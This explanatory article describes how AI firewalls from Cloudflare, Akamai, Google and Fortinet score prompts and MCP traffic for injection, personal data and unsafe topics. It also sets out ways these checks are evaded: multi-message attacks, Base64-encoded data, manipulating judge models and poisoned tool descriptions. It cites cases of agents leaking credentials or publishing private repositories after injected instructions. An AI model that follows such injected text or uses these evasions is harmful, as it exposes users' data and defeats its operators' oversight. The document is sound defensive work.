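An AI firewall estimates whether text on its way to a language model is an attack, and the operator decides what happens to suspicious requests. The shop could put one in front of its chat assistant, or in front of the tool that uses a model to judge customers' complaints. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for roughly a fifth of the web, documents its product in enough detail to follow a request from start to finish. Molteni outlined the design in *Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI* in 2024, and Cloudflare made the product generally available in March 2026 under the name AI Security for Apps.

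### From request to decision

Requests to a website that uses Cloudflare pass through Cloudflare's network before reaching the site. The firewall has to work out which of the site's endpoints (the addresses that accept requests) lead to a language model. Cloudflare looks at how endpoints behave, because searching for names such as "chat" could miss a product search or property valuation tool that uses a model. According to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps Reference Architecture*, most language-model endpoints take more than a second to respond, while most others take less. About 80% of language-model endpoints also send data at under 4 kilobytes per second. Programs that generate invoices or QR codes can be just as slow, so Cloudflare filters out the types it knows. The method needs a fair amount of traffic, so it can miss new or rarely used endpoints.

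The firewall scans only endpoints labelled `cf-llm`. The reference architecture describes the labelling as automatic, but Cloudflare's *Get started with AI Security for Apps* tells operators to save each discovered endpoint and add the label themselves. Operators should check the labels before relying on the scan.

When a request reaches a labelled endpoint, the firewall has to find the prompt in the request body. According to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026), the firewall recognises the formats of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other companies, and scans the whole body if it matches none of them. Scanning everything makes the firewall less likely to miss the prompt, but a customer's name in a separate field could set off the personal-data detector even though the model never receives it. In March, Cloudflare said operators would soon be able to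 specify where the prompt is. The detectors handle only requests marked as JSON, the format MCP uses, so a prompt sent in another format goes through unscanned.

The firewall runs its detectors for prompt injection, personal data and topics at the same time, so the slowest one determines the delay. Radwan and Deschamps describe a two-second limit in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, after which the firewall continues with whatever results it has. They wrote this before Cloudflare added the injection detector. If the limit applies to that detector too, a request can reach the operator's rules without an injection score.

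In October 2026 Cloudflare added a field that lists which detectors reported a failure, so an operator can write a rule for those requests. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2026) does not specify whether running out of time counts as a failure. Cloudflare's AI Gateway, a separate product, is stricter: according to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, if an operator has chosen to block any category of content, the gateway blocks requests whenever its checking model doesn't respond. Blocking is safer for an assistant that can issue refunds, but a shop whose assistant only recommends shoes may prefer to let customers through during a fault.

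Finally, the firewall attaches the results to the request as fields, and the operator's rules act on them. A rule can log the request, block it, or send a challenge to check that the sender is human. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps fields* includes a field that records whether the firewall found a prompt at all, which helps an operator notice when the extraction step is failing. If the operator writes no rules, the firewall records suspected attacks but doesn't block them.

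Akamai's Firewall for AI and Google's Model Armor follow a similar sequence, but they also check the model's replies for signs of an attack.

| | Cloudflare | Akamai | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | In front of the website | On Akamai's network, or as a service that the application calls | A service that the application or a gateway calls |
| Text checked for injection | Requests | Requests and replies | Requests and replies |
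| Result | Score from 1 to 99 | Risk score, then monitor, modify or deny | High, medium or low confidence |
| Who blocks | Cloudflare, under the operator's rules | Akamai, or the program that called it | The program that called it |

Akamai's *Protect your AI apps* lists the product as having limited availability. Operators whose applications run outside Akamai's network have to call its detection service themselves. Zuplo's *Akamai Firewall for AI Policy* describes a connector that does this for each incoming request. The connector blocks the request if Akamai returns a rule marked "deny", but by default only logs rules marked "alert". Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* likewise states that the calling program is responsible for acting on the service's results. Such services don't protect an application that fails to call them or ignores their results.

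### Pattern lists, classifiers and judges

The simplest detector is a list of phrases and patterns common in attacks. Checking a text against the list takes almost no time, and an operator can see which pattern matched. But like a WAF's rules against SQL injection, the list misses some reworded attacks and flags some harmless text. Radwan and Deschamps reject keyword lists for topic detection because the lists are easy to bypass and ignore context, so they miss many of the texts they should find. Some products also compare the meaning of a text with a stored collection of known attacks. This can catch a paraphrase but still depends on the attack resembling an earlier one.

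A small fine-tuned classifier is a compact language model that developers have trained on examples of attacks and harmless text to tell the two apart. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a median delay of 14.3 milliseconds for its model. With different server settings, the same model took 32.75 milliseconds, so published delays are comparable only if they come from the same test. A detector can also run several classifiers and send some texts on for a slower second analysis. *Gate AI* (2026) reports a median delay of 53 milliseconds for such a system, but 5% of requests took longer than 571 milliseconds.

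The third kind of detector is a general language model that receives the text with an instruction to decide whether it is an attack. This judge needs no special training and can take more context into account than a small classifier, but it is usually slower and more expensive to run. Its results depend heavily on how the developer words the instruction. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes a test of four versions of the instruction on 10,054 harmless texts and indirect injections. With one version, the judge caught 11% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the harmless texts. With another, it caught 93% and wrongly flagged 18.9%.

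A judge model also reads text that the attacker wrote, so the attacker can try to influence its verdict. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, found a way to evade the judge in Rebuff, an open-source detection program. *CourtGuard* (2025) uses several models to assess the case for and against treating a text as an attack before giving a verdict. It raised fewer false alarms than a single model asked directly but missed more attacks.

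Cloudflare's reference architecture mentions language models specialised for each threat but doesn't name the one that produces the injection score. For unsafe topics, Radwan and Deschamps chose Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta trained to classify harmful content. They say that running such a large model with little delay is a challenge.

### What a score of 35 means

Cloudflare's injection score runs from 1 to 99, and lower scores are more suspicious. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* classifies the likelihood of injection as high for scores of 1 to 19, moderate for 20 to 49 and low for 50 to 99. The score has no effect until the operator chooses a threshold. For example, a request that scores 35 gets through a rule that blocks scores below 20, triggers a challenge under a rule that challenges scores below 40, and is blocked under a rule that blocks scores below 50.

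Raising Cloudflare's threshold blocks more attacks and more harmless requests. Google's "High" setting flags the least because it requires high confidence, so an operator could mistake it for the most protective setting. Google suggests starting with "Medium" for prompt injection, but recommends "High" for applications like Gemini Enterprise to avoid false positives.

Cloudflare's documentation doesn't give the share of requests with a particular score that turn out to be attacks, so the score is better understood as a ranking from more to less suspicious than as a probability. A score of 15, for example, doesn't mean an 85% chance of an attack. The reference architecture states that a score below 20 "signifies a prompt injection attack", but the score's own documentation mentions only a high likelihood of one.

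An operator can combine the injection score with other information about the request. One of Cloudflare's example rules blocks a request only if its injection score is below 30 and its bot score is below 20 (a low bot score suggests that a program sent the request). Requiring both reduces false alarms, but a person who types an attack into a browser will get past this rule even with an injection score of 1. A second rule could block the lowest injection scores regardless of bot score. Bot scores are less useful for an MCP server, since its legitimate clients are programs too.

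Cloudflare advises operators to log suspicious requests before blocking any. Its *Log mode versus production mode* describes a ready-made rule set that records the full request in encrypted form, so operators can compare prompts with their scores. According to Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Cloudflare extended encrypted logging to operators' own rules on 12 November. Neither mode records the model's reply, so the log alone can't show whether an attack worked.

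Operators can find false alarms in a log of flagged requests, but the log leaves out attacks that the detector scored as harmless. Cloudflare tells operators to raise the threshold if they find attacks getting through, but doesn't explain how to find them. Google advises testing the filter on known good and known bad examples, which helps operators find missed attacks, at least those of a kind they have thought of.

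### How many alarms are real

A detector's recall is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags. Precision, the share of flagged requests that are attacks, matters most to the person reading the alarms.

Precision depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detector:

precision = (recall × attacks) / (recall × attacks + false positive rate × harmless requests)

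An invented example shows what a 1% false positive rate means in practice. Suppose the shop's assistant receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks, and the detector has 95% recall.

| | 1% false positive rate | 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| All alarms | 10,940 | 1,949 |
| Precision | About 9% | About 49% |

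At the 1% false positive rate, more than nine in ten alarms are false. At a minute each, an employee would need about 180 hours to read them all. If the shop blocks every flagged request, it turns away 9,990 harmless requests to stop 950 attacks, and 50 attacks still get through. Improving recall hardly raises precision, which would be only about 9% even if the detector caught all 1,000 attacks. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% raises precision much more, because nearly all the traffic is harmless.

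A second signal can have a similar effect. Suppose bots sent 80% of the correctly flagged attacks but only 10% of the wrongly flagged requests. A rule that also requires a low bot score would then block 760 attacks and 999 harmless requests, which raises precision from 9% to 43%. But the rule lets through another 190 attacks, so recall falls from 95% to 76%.

The same detector is much more precise when attacks are common. If 100,000 of the million requests were attacks, it would flag 95,000 of them and 9,000 harmless requests, so about 91% of its alarms would be correct. Its alarms may therefore be reliable on a forgotten test server that gets few visitors except attackers, but a nuisance on a busy shop's server, where most requests are harmless.

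The judge in *When Benchmarks Lie* would perform poorly on the shop's traffic. With the instruction that caught 93% of attacks, it would raise about 188,800 false alarms per million requests. Using the instruction that caught 11% would reduce the false alarms to about 14,000, but the judge would miss 890 of the 1,000 attacks. In both cases, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real attacks. The test used different texts from those a shop receives, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem.

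### A student's question

A student might ask a university's assistant why a well-known attack phrase works on some chatbots, and quote the phrase. The request is harmless, but a pattern list would flag it, and a classifier might too if the phrase appeared mostly in attacks in its training data. Cloudflare acknowledges a similar problem with creative writing, which it says may resemble an injection attempt.

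If the question scored 12, every threshold Cloudflare suggests would block it. A rule that also required a low bot score would probably let it through, because the student is using a browser. But an attacker who typed the same phrase into a browser as a command would also get through, because the bot score only helps distinguish programs from people.

In tests, safety classifiers have often flagged harmless text about sensitive subjects. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) reports that Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM, flagged 54.9% of 532 texts labelled as safe in BeaverTails, a public data set built around harmful subjects. The paper calls this a serious concern for practical use, although its own classifier flagged 47.4%. These rates concern harmful content in general, so they don't predict how often a detector would flag questions about prompt injection. They do show that a false positive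 rate depends on the traffic, so a university whose students are taking a computer security course would see far more false alarms than a shoe shop with the same firewall.

A challenge would annoy the student less than a block would. Google recommends giving users a way to report wrongful blocks. In its example block message, Cloudflare asks the sender to rephrase the request. This helps the student, but an attacker also learns from it that the wording was the problem.

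### An attack spread over several messages

A customer can also build an attack over several messages. The first might set up an imaginary situation, and later ones might ask for something that is forbidden only in the context of that situation. If no single message looks suspicious, a detector that scores each one separately has little evidence of an attack.

Google states that Model Armor inspects each prompt and response independently and doesn't keep track of the conversation. An attack spread over several messages is therefore likely to get past it unless one message is suspicious enough by itself or the model's reply triggers a filter.

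Cloudflare's prompt injection score may depend on how the application sends its messages. In the common chat format, an application resends the whole conversation with each new message, and Cloudflare's rule for this format extracts every message in the request. The detector could consider the earlier messages along with the latest one, though Cloudflare doesn't document whether it scores them together. If the application stores the conversation on its own server and the browser sends only the newest message, the firewall in front of the application receives that message without the earlier ones.

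Cloudflare also lets operators use the injection score in rate-limiting rules, which restrict how many requests a sender can make. Such a rule could slow down someone who sends several moderately suspicious messages in a row, but it would not stop a series of messages that all look harmless.

### What vendors publish and what others have tested

Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps*, a product brief from February 2026, gives no recall or false positive rate, and neither does the documentation for the score. Akamai's *Firewall for AI*, a brief from March 2025, gives no accuracy figures either. Google describes the false positive risk of its three settings only as "very low", "moderate" and "high". Customers can't calculate from this how many alarms to expect. The published comparisons discussed here don't supply the missing rates because they test other detectors.

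Developers of smaller detectors do publish figures, but mostly from their own tests. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a classifier called PromptSentinel-X had 98.49% accuracy and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The test set came from the same collection as the training examples, which makes the task easier than judging unfamiliar traffic. It also had only 465 texts, so a rate of 0.5% means two false alarms at most. Even if all 465 texts were harmless, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, which would add 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

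Sentinel, a detector from Qualifire, scored 97.6% on a benchmark that Qualifire also created. Qualifire's paper, as quoted in *CourtGuard*, reports 65.2% for a widely used ProtectAI classifier on the same benchmark. The gap may be real, but a company that designs both the detector and the test can favour its own product, even unintentionally.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that its model missed 4 of 4,417 Russian injection attacks and caught 88% of English ones. These test sets contained no harmless text, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both. The developers advise reading recall, the share of attacks caught, together with the rate of wrongly blocked requests.

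*When Benchmarks Lie* offers a tougher comparison, using about 105,000 texts. Its own classifier works from the internal calculations of a Llama model instead of the text alone. The researchers trained it on all but one of their data sets and tested it on the one left out, so the test material was unfamiliar.

| Detector | Harmful requests flagged | Jailbreaks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2, a small classifier from Meta | 36.7% | 48.5% |
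| LlamaGuard | 97.4% | 28.9% |
| Llama model as judge | 85.8% | 60.0% |
| The researchers' classifier, normal threshold | 69.7% | 71.2% |
| The researchers' classifier, cautious threshold | 64.7% | 59.5% |

LlamaGuard caught nearly all the openly harmful requests but fewer than a third of the jailbreaks, so an operator can't rely on a topic detector to find attacks. The table shows only recall, which a detector can raise by flagging more harmless text. For indirect injection, at a false positive rate of 3.5%, the researchers' classifier caught 68.2% of the attacks and the best practical version of the judge caught 46.0%. The researchers were testing their own method, so this comparison isn't fully independent. Still, both results are far below the 95% in the shop example, and the false positive rate is more than three times as high.

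Gakh and Bahsi tested three of other people's open-source programs: LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff. They attacked a document assistant with 11,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its developer's instructions, keeping only prompts that worked reliably, and added 1,000 harmless requests. They recommend Vigil where false alarms must be rare and Rebuff for average needs. Vigil and Rebuff can also place a secret word in the developer's instructions and raise an alarm if it appears in the model's reply, but Gakh and Bahsi found this safeguard ineffective.

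Their results cover only one type of attack, and attacks outnumbered harmless requests by eleven to one. At that ratio, the detector from the shop example, with 95% recall and 1% false positives, would flag 10,450 of 11,000 attacks and 10 of 1,000 harmless requests. Its precision would be 99.9%, compared with 9% in the shop. Customers therefore have to recalculate the precision from any such test for their own traffic. All these tests also use fixed sets of attacks, which are easier to detect than those of an attacker who can change the wording after each block.

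## How an AI firewall detects personal data and topics

AI firewalls have separate detectors for personal data, such as card numbers, and for topics, such as medical advice. A prompt injection score doesn't measure either. The operator's rules can act on each result independently.

### Recognising personal data

Some personal data follows a fixed pattern. Payment card numbers, for example, end in a check digit, which software can check with the Luhn algorithm to catch most typing errors. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The number is valid only if the total is a multiple of 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number that payment companies use for testing, the total is 30. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the check would fail.

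A detector can use this checksum to tell card numbers from other long numbers. About one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes, so the check would remove about 90% of the false alarms caused by, for example, random 16-digit tracking numbers. US Social Security numbers have no check digit, so a detector has to rely on their format and the surrounding words.

Names and addresses have no fixed pattern, so detectors usually find them with named entity recognition, in which a model learns from examples to label words as people, places or other types based on context. In "Paris hasn't received her parcel", the word "her" suggests that Paris is a customer and not a city. Mistakes are more likely in short messages because the model has less context.

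Cloudflare's *PII detection* describes a model of this kind, which detects 13 categories of personally identifiable information (PII): names, locations, dates and times, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, IP addresses, payment cards, bank accounts, passports, driving licences, tax numbers and US Social Security numbers. It has no category for passwords or health information. Cloudflare doesn't mention a checksum, so an operator would have to test whether the model mistakes tracking numbers for card numbers.

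The firewall also sets a general field to "true" if it finds any of the 13 categories. A request for delivery on Tuesday could trigger it, because Tuesday is a date. Cloudflare warns that blocking on this field alone will cause many false positives, and advises operators to specify the categories they care about. For example, a shop could block card numbers, log email addresses and ignore names.

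The operator can write a regular expression (a text pattern) to detect formats that only one organisation uses, such as employee numbers made of "EMP-" followed by six digits. Cloudflare also suggests this for API keys with a known prefix. The rule searches the raw request body, so it can match text that never reaches the model. It also inspects only a limited part of the body and misses employee numbers typed without the hyphen.

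Google Cloud's Model Armor has two settings for sensitive data. The basic setting looks for credit card numbers, financial account numbers, two kinds of US identification number, and Google Cloud's own credentials and API keys. A European shop using this setting would get no alert for a customer's name, home address or phone number. The advanced setting covers more types of data and can remove or replace the data instead of blocking the whole message. A customer who pastes in a card number can then continue the conversation, but replacing a phone number would be unhelpful if the customer wanted a call.

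### Data in a prompt and data in a reply

A card number that a customer types into a chat is a concern mainly because the shop may log it or send it to the company that runs the model. If a card number appears in the assistant's reply, it may reach someone who shouldn't have it. A filter on prompts cannot catch personal data that first appears in a reply. For example, the request "Where is order 48213?" contains no personal data, but the reply may include an address.

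Cloudflare's AI Security for Apps scans only incoming requests, according to Cloudflare's August 2026 overview, although Radwan and Deschamps had described inspecting replies as a major part of the company's plans. Akamai says its firewall can check both requests and replies for sensitive data and toxic language, and Model Armor can also do this.

Cloudflare does inspect replies in AI Gateway, which passes messages between an application and its model provider. Cloudflare says the gateway's data scan covers both prompts and replies. Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* explains that a separate feature, Guardrails, checks both for unsafe content. A shop that has only the web firewall gets neither check. To use them, its developers must send the application's model traffic through the gateway.

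Many chat applications stream replies, displaying the text piece by piece as the model produces it. A filter cannot take back text the user has already received, so it can either hold the text until it finishes checking, which makes the user wait, or release some of it earlier and risk letting protected data through.

AI Gateway's data scan buffers the whole reply. Bifrost's *Google Model Armor* describes another company's gateway, which uses Google's filter and also buffers the whole reply. F5's filter returns one complete response even if the application requested a stream, and F5's *Streaming support* acknowledges that this "breaks the real-time typing experience".

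Zuplo's gateway, which can use Akamai's detectors, checks streamed replies in batches. By default, it holds each batch of five stream events (small pieces of the reply) until Akamai approves it, according to Zuplo's *Akamai AI Firewall Policy*. If Akamai denies a later batch, the stream stops, but the user keeps everything that arrived before. Zuplo doesn't document whether each check includes the earlier batches. If checks cover only the new batch, an address split between two batches could go undetected.

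Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, which describes a fourth gateway, warns that unsafe text in a stream may appear briefly before the gateway cuts the connection. That may be acceptable for an insult but is much less so for a password, because a receiving program can save whatever arrives. Google has offered its own streaming checks as a preview since May 2026, with a choice between buffered and real-time modes, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*.

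Guardrails treats streamed replies differently depending on which Cloudflare address the application calls. At one address, Cloudflare waits for the whole reply, checks it and delivers it in one piece. At the other, it streams the full reply and only logs what it would have blocked. A developer who tested with the first address and then switched to the second would lose the protection without seeing an error.

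Some replies go unchecked. Zuplo's gateway passes on a successful reply without scanning it if it cannot parse the body. In July 2025 Google announced that its sensitive-data filter would return "SKIP_DETECTION" for any text over its token limit (a token is about four characters). An application should not treat this result as clean, because a reply containing thousands of customer records is likely to exceed the limit.

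### Fixed categories and custom topics

Cloudflare chose Llama Guard 3 to detect unsafe topics. The model labels each prompt "safe" or "unsafe" and gives a category for the unsafe ones. Radwan and Deschamps point out that it has no information from after its training data was collected, so it may misclassify a prompt about a recent election or a new accusation against a public figure.

The categories have changed since then. Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* lists 14, with codes from S1 to S14, including defamation, privacy, elections and "specialized advice". By October 2026, Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.unsafe_topic_categories* had only six:

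- violence and weapons
- non-violent crime
- sexual content
- child safety
- hate and discrimination
- self-harm and suicide

Cloudflare doesn't state whether it still uses Llama Guard for the new list. Operators whose rules use the old codes should check that the rules still match. They should also read the definitions, because "hate and discrimination" now includes content that promotes dishonesty or professional misconduct. A request for help with a misleading advert could be put in the same category as racist abuse.

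A fixed list of topics cannot cover every company's rules. A bank, for example, may not want its assistant to give investment advice, although the subject is safe. Cloudflare's customers can define up to 20 custom topics, each with a label for use in rules and a description of at most 50 characters. A zero-shot classifier, which needs no training examples for the topic, compares the meaning of each prompt with each description.

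The wording of a topic's description affects which prompts it matches. In Cloudflare's example, "financial advice" matches both a prompt that asks whether to invest savings in index funds and one that mentions a finance team's quarterly report, while "seeking financial advice" matches only the first. Cloudflare therefore recommends describing what the user is trying to do.

Cloudflare gives inconsistent guidance on lists of names. It rates a description made up of three company names as "okay" because it "works for known names", but warns further down that the classifier uses only the first item in such a list. Until Cloudflare clarifies this, an operator should give each name its own topic or describe the intent instead.

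The classifier scores each prompt's relevance to every topic from 1 to 99, and Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.custom_topic_categories* specifies that lower scores mean greater relevance. A prompt that scores 12 for "seeking financial advice" is probably a request for financial advice. The score doesn't measure harm or the likelihood of an attack. Cloudflare calls a threshold of 20 strict and one of 50 permissive. Strict here means that the rule requires a closer match, so it acts on fewer prompts.

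The firewall's topic classifiers receive the text of the prompt, or the whole request body if the firewall can't locate the prompt. They don't receive the model's answer or the sender's job title. If the application resends the whole conversation with each message, the firewall may count old text again. It would then log a phone number from a customer's first message again with every later message, and a single conversation could look like a dozen disclosures.

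### Three questions about the same request

The injection, personal-data and topic detectors can return any combination of results, as the invented requests in the table show. The table gives the correct results, which a real detector may not return.

| Request | Is it prompt injection? | Does it contain protected data? | What is it about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer gives their own phone number so that the courier can call | No | Yes, a phone number | Delivery |
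| Someone asks for a soup recipe and tells the assistant to disregard its developer's instructions | Yes | No | Cooking |
| A nurse asks how much paracetamol counts as an overdose | No | No | Overdoses |
| A programmer pastes in an error message that includes a database password | No | Yes, a password | Software |
| Someone tells the assistant to drop its rules and describe a named patient's overdose | Yes | Yes, a name | Overdoses |
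| A customer asks for the delivery address on a stranger's order | No | No | Delivery |

A rule that blocked every request that triggered any detector would block the customer with the phone number and quite possibly the nurse. It would probably let the programmer's password through, because none of Cloudflare's 13 categories covers passwords. It would also let the last request through, although answering it would leak a stranger's address.

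The nurse's question is difficult even for a good topic detector. In August 2026, Cloudflare still defined the self-harm category as content that would encourage or endorse suicide, self-injury or disordered eating, which her question does not do. The newer definition adds instructions for self-harm. Her question provides none, but an accurate answer would contain a dangerous dose, so a classifier might reasonably flag the question or not. Someone planning an overdose could type the same sentence and also claim to be a nurse.

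A hospital could log this category on a staff-only assistant and handle it more carefully on its public website. Even there, simply blocking the prompt may be the wrong response, since a person in danger needs to know where to get help.

### What a personal-data detector cannot judge

A personal-data detector can identify a phone number in a reply, but it cannot determine whether the recipient is entitled to see it. Suppose the shop's assistant writes "We will call you on" followed by Anna's number. The reply is fine if it goes to Anna, but it is a leak if the server mixes up its users and sends it to Ben. The detector returns the same category in both cases because the text is the same.

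Blocking every phone number and address in replies would prevent that leak but make the order-lookup tool useless. The application has to check that the record belongs to the logged-in user, preferably before fetching it. A detector is more useful for data that should never appear in any reply, such as a full card number or the server's own API key.

Encoding hides data from a detector that doesn't decode it. Base64, a common encoding that uses letters, digits and a few symbols, turns a card number into text with no long run of digits, so pattern matching and checksums won't detect it. Google Cloud states that Model Armor doesn't decode or inspect Base64, hexadecimal, URL encoding or ciphertext. A filter could decode the common formats before scanning, but an attacker who controls what the model writes could ask for a less common one.

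Rewording has a similar effect. A reply can identify a customer by mentioning her profession, village and recent divorce, without containing a name or a number. A recogniser may label the village as a location, but an operator who followed Cloudflare's advice will probably have left locations out of the blocking rule.

Many of a company's secrets are not personal data. The private equity firm's exposed tables included details of planned deals, and Wiz found an organisation's full list of security flaws. An operator could define a custom topic for acquisitions, but Cloudflare's classifier would apply it only to incoming prompts. It might catch an outsider's question about a deal, but it would miss details of the deal in the answer to a different question.

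### What accuracy figures exist

Cloudflare gives no recall or false positive rate for its personal-data detector or its topic detectors either. In the tests from the previous section, LlamaGuard caught nearly all the openly harmful requests, while Granite Guardian flagged more than half of the harmless texts on sensitive subjects. These results come from different models and different texts, so they don't describe one product, but they suggest that a topic detector is more likely to misjudge the nurse than to misjudge someone who openly asks for help with a crime.

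Neither test measured how many names or addresses a personal-data detector misses. An operator can calculate how many random numbers will pass a checksum, but has to measure a trained recogniser's error rate by testing it on text like the operator's own.

Published rates are even less transferable because detection quality can vary by language. Google tested its filters for harmful content and prompt injection in nine languages: English, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, German, Mandarin Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Google warns that quality may vary in other languages and gives no separate rates for the nine. For sensitive data, Google Cloud notes that language support depends on the type of data. Since February 2026, Model Armor has used the language an application specifies without checking it, so it evaluates a Spanish message labelled as English as if it were English.

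Cloudflare accepts only printable ASCII characters in custom topic descriptions, so they can't be written in Japanese, Arabic or accented French. It asks for a short English phrase and doesn't document how well the classifier matches that phrase with prompts in other languages. Recall may well differ between languages. HiveTraceGuard-Pro had higher recall on Russian attacks than on English ones, although the two test sets were not the same.

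An operator with customers in several languages can test the filter by sending it invented messages with typical local names and addresses and counting the misses. The test has to be fairly large, because a detector that finds all of 100 invented Polish addresses could still have a true miss rate of about 3%.

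## What a firewall can see of MCP traffic

A detector built for chat prompts can score any text, but it doesn't separate the parts of an MCP message that a language model will read from the rest. Cloudflare's AI firewall scans the whole body of a request if it doesn't recognise the format, and its launch announcement in March 2026 didn't mention MCP. If the firewall doesn't recognise MCP messages, a tool call containing an order number and a delivery note reaches the detectors as one block of text, with the tool's name mixed in.

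MCP servers may not be scanned at all, because Cloudflare finds the endpoints to scan mainly by their slow replies. A server that looks up orders in a database will probably reply too fast to be detected this way, so its operator would have to label it by hand.

### What the firewall has to parse

Model Context Protocol (MCP) messages use JSON-RPC, a format in which each request names a method and supplies its parameters. Under the protocol's July 2026 rules, each web request to a server contains exactly one message. To inspect a tool call, a firewall must find the method, the tool's name and the arguments, some of which may be nested inside others. It can then reject invalid values, such as an order number that contains letters, and send only the free text to an injection detector.

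A reply to `tools/list` contains the tool descriptions, where a malicious operator would put poisoned text. A reply to `tools/call` contains the tool's result, which could include text from a stranger, such as a delivery note. The server may send either reply as a single JSON object or as a stream of events, with progress messages before the final response. MCP streams are easier to filter than chat streams because the result of a tool call arrives in one piece at the end. A firewall can hold that piece, check it and release it without cutting off a sentence halfway. However, the specification advises servers to send a header meant to stop proxies from holding streams back, so an operator should check that the firewall still inspects them.

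Text can also travel in places a chat filter wouldn't check. If a tool needs a confirmation or a missing detail from the user, the server requests it in its reply, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. The answer is separate from the arguments, so the firewall has to inspect both. According to Model Context Protocol, clients may also store a tool list for as long as the server permits. The firewall can inspect the list only when the client fetches it, so a new detection rule doesn't apply to lists already stored.

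The July revision simplified some of this work by no longer letting servers start requests. In versions from March to November 2025, servers could send requests to the client through an open stream, and clients could open a separate stream just to listen. A firewall still has to handle this older behavior if the server behind it accepts older clients.

### Rules based on headers

Until July, a tool call's method and tool name appeared only in the request body. Model Context Protocol's *HTTP standardization*, the proposal that changed this, overstates the earlier limitation when it says that WAFs "cannot apply policies based on MCP-specific fields". A WAF that parses JSON could apply such policies, but few operators seem to have tried. The Agentic AI Foundation, the fund that now oversees MCP, reports that nobody wrote such rules in most cases it had seen.

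Clients now have to copy the method and the tool's name into headers. Suppose the shop adds a tool for leaving delivery notes. A call to it would look like this, without some of the required fields:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: add_delivery_note
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "add_delivery_note",
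    "arguments": { "order_number": "48213", "note": "Leave at no. 12." }
  }
}
```

An ordinary WAF can now use the request headers alone to limit each caller to a few delivery notes a minute, or to block a tool for everyone outside the company's network. But the text of the note is only in the body, so a rule based on these headers can't detect prompt injection.

A client could put the name of a harmless tool in the header and a different one in the body, and a firewall that reads only the header would then apply the wrong rule. The specification requires servers to reject any request where the two differ. Firewalls that enforce rules based on these headers should also reject requests that use an older protocol version, according to the Model Context Protocol, because older versions don't require this check. Header-based rules depend on the server making the check, so operators should test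 their servers with a deliberate mismatch. If they still serve older clients, the firewall has to read the body of those clients' requests.

Server developers can mark other arguments, such as the region where a database should run a query, to be copied into headers. The proposal advises against marking passwords, keys or personal data, because every proxy and logging system along the way can read headers. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri warn in *The New MCP Specification* that developers may mark such data by accident. A firewall that logs headers would then store it.

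### What the messages leave out

A firewall in front of the shop's server can see a request for the status of order 48213, but not why the assistant made it. The request can be identical whether the customer asked about that order or the model found the number in planted text. The conversation stays in the host, so the firewall sees neither the user's question nor any reasoning the model produced before the call.

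The firewall also doesn't see calls to other servers. If an assistant reads a confidential file through one server and emails it through another, each operator's firewall sees an ordinary request. In Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, the assistant used a single server to read the private repositories and publish their contents, so a firewall in front of that server could in principle have connected the reading with the publishing. Even then, it couldn't have determined whether the user wanted the information published.

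Since the July revision, a firewall can no longer group one caller's requests by session ID. Servers could previously assign this ID, and the client sent it with every later message. The firewall now has to use something else, such as the caller's access token. A server without a login has no tokens, so its firewall has only network addresses, which many callers may share, and any handles that the server issues. Each request should name the client program and its version, but the client supplies that information and could send anything.

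### Which attacks pass through it

If an outsider attacks a tool directly, the request passes through the operator's firewall unless the server accepts traffic by another route. The firewall can inspect the request's arguments, but not what the server does with them. It won't see the database query the server builds or, in a server-side request forgery attack, the internal address the server fetches.

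A free-text complaint to a model behind a tool also passes through the firewall, so a detector can score it. In the case Wiz described, where an agent returned cloud credentials after a request for "routine maintenance", the request and the reply would have passed through the firewall, but the agent's call to the metadata service in between would not. A rule against credentials in replies might have prevented the leak even if the injection detector had rated the request harmless.

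Attacks on a caller's model travel from the server to the caller, so a firewall protects the caller only if it inspects what the server returns, including tool descriptions, results and prompt templates. The operator pays for this inspection, but it mostly benefits other people's users, so operators have less reason to turn it on.

None of this helps a user who connects to a hostile server. The user's employer could instead route all staff MCP traffic through its own gateway. The gateway would see tool lists and results from every remote server, along with the data that assistants send out, so it could detect when information from one server is sent to another. It would miss local servers that use stdio, because those messages never leave the user's machine.

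Cloudflare has offered MCP Server Portals since 2025. *The next generation of MCP* (Carey, 2026) says the product helps companies adopt MCP securely, but doesn't say whether it inspects the text of messages.

### FortiWeb inspects both directions

FortiWeb, Fortinet's web application firewall, has a feature built for MCP. According to Fortinet's *MCP Protocol*, it works as a reverse proxy, so clients connect to FortiWeb, which passes their messages on to the server. It checks the tool calls that clients send and the tool descriptions and prompt templates that the server returns.

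Operators can turn on three checks:

- Signature detection looks for known attack patterns, such as shell commands, in methods, tool names and arguments.
- Poisoning protection looks for text that tries to manipulate a model or make it disclose data.
- Schema validation compares each message with the official format for its version of MCP. This catches malformed messages, but the official format doesn't specify that one particular shop's order numbers have five digits.

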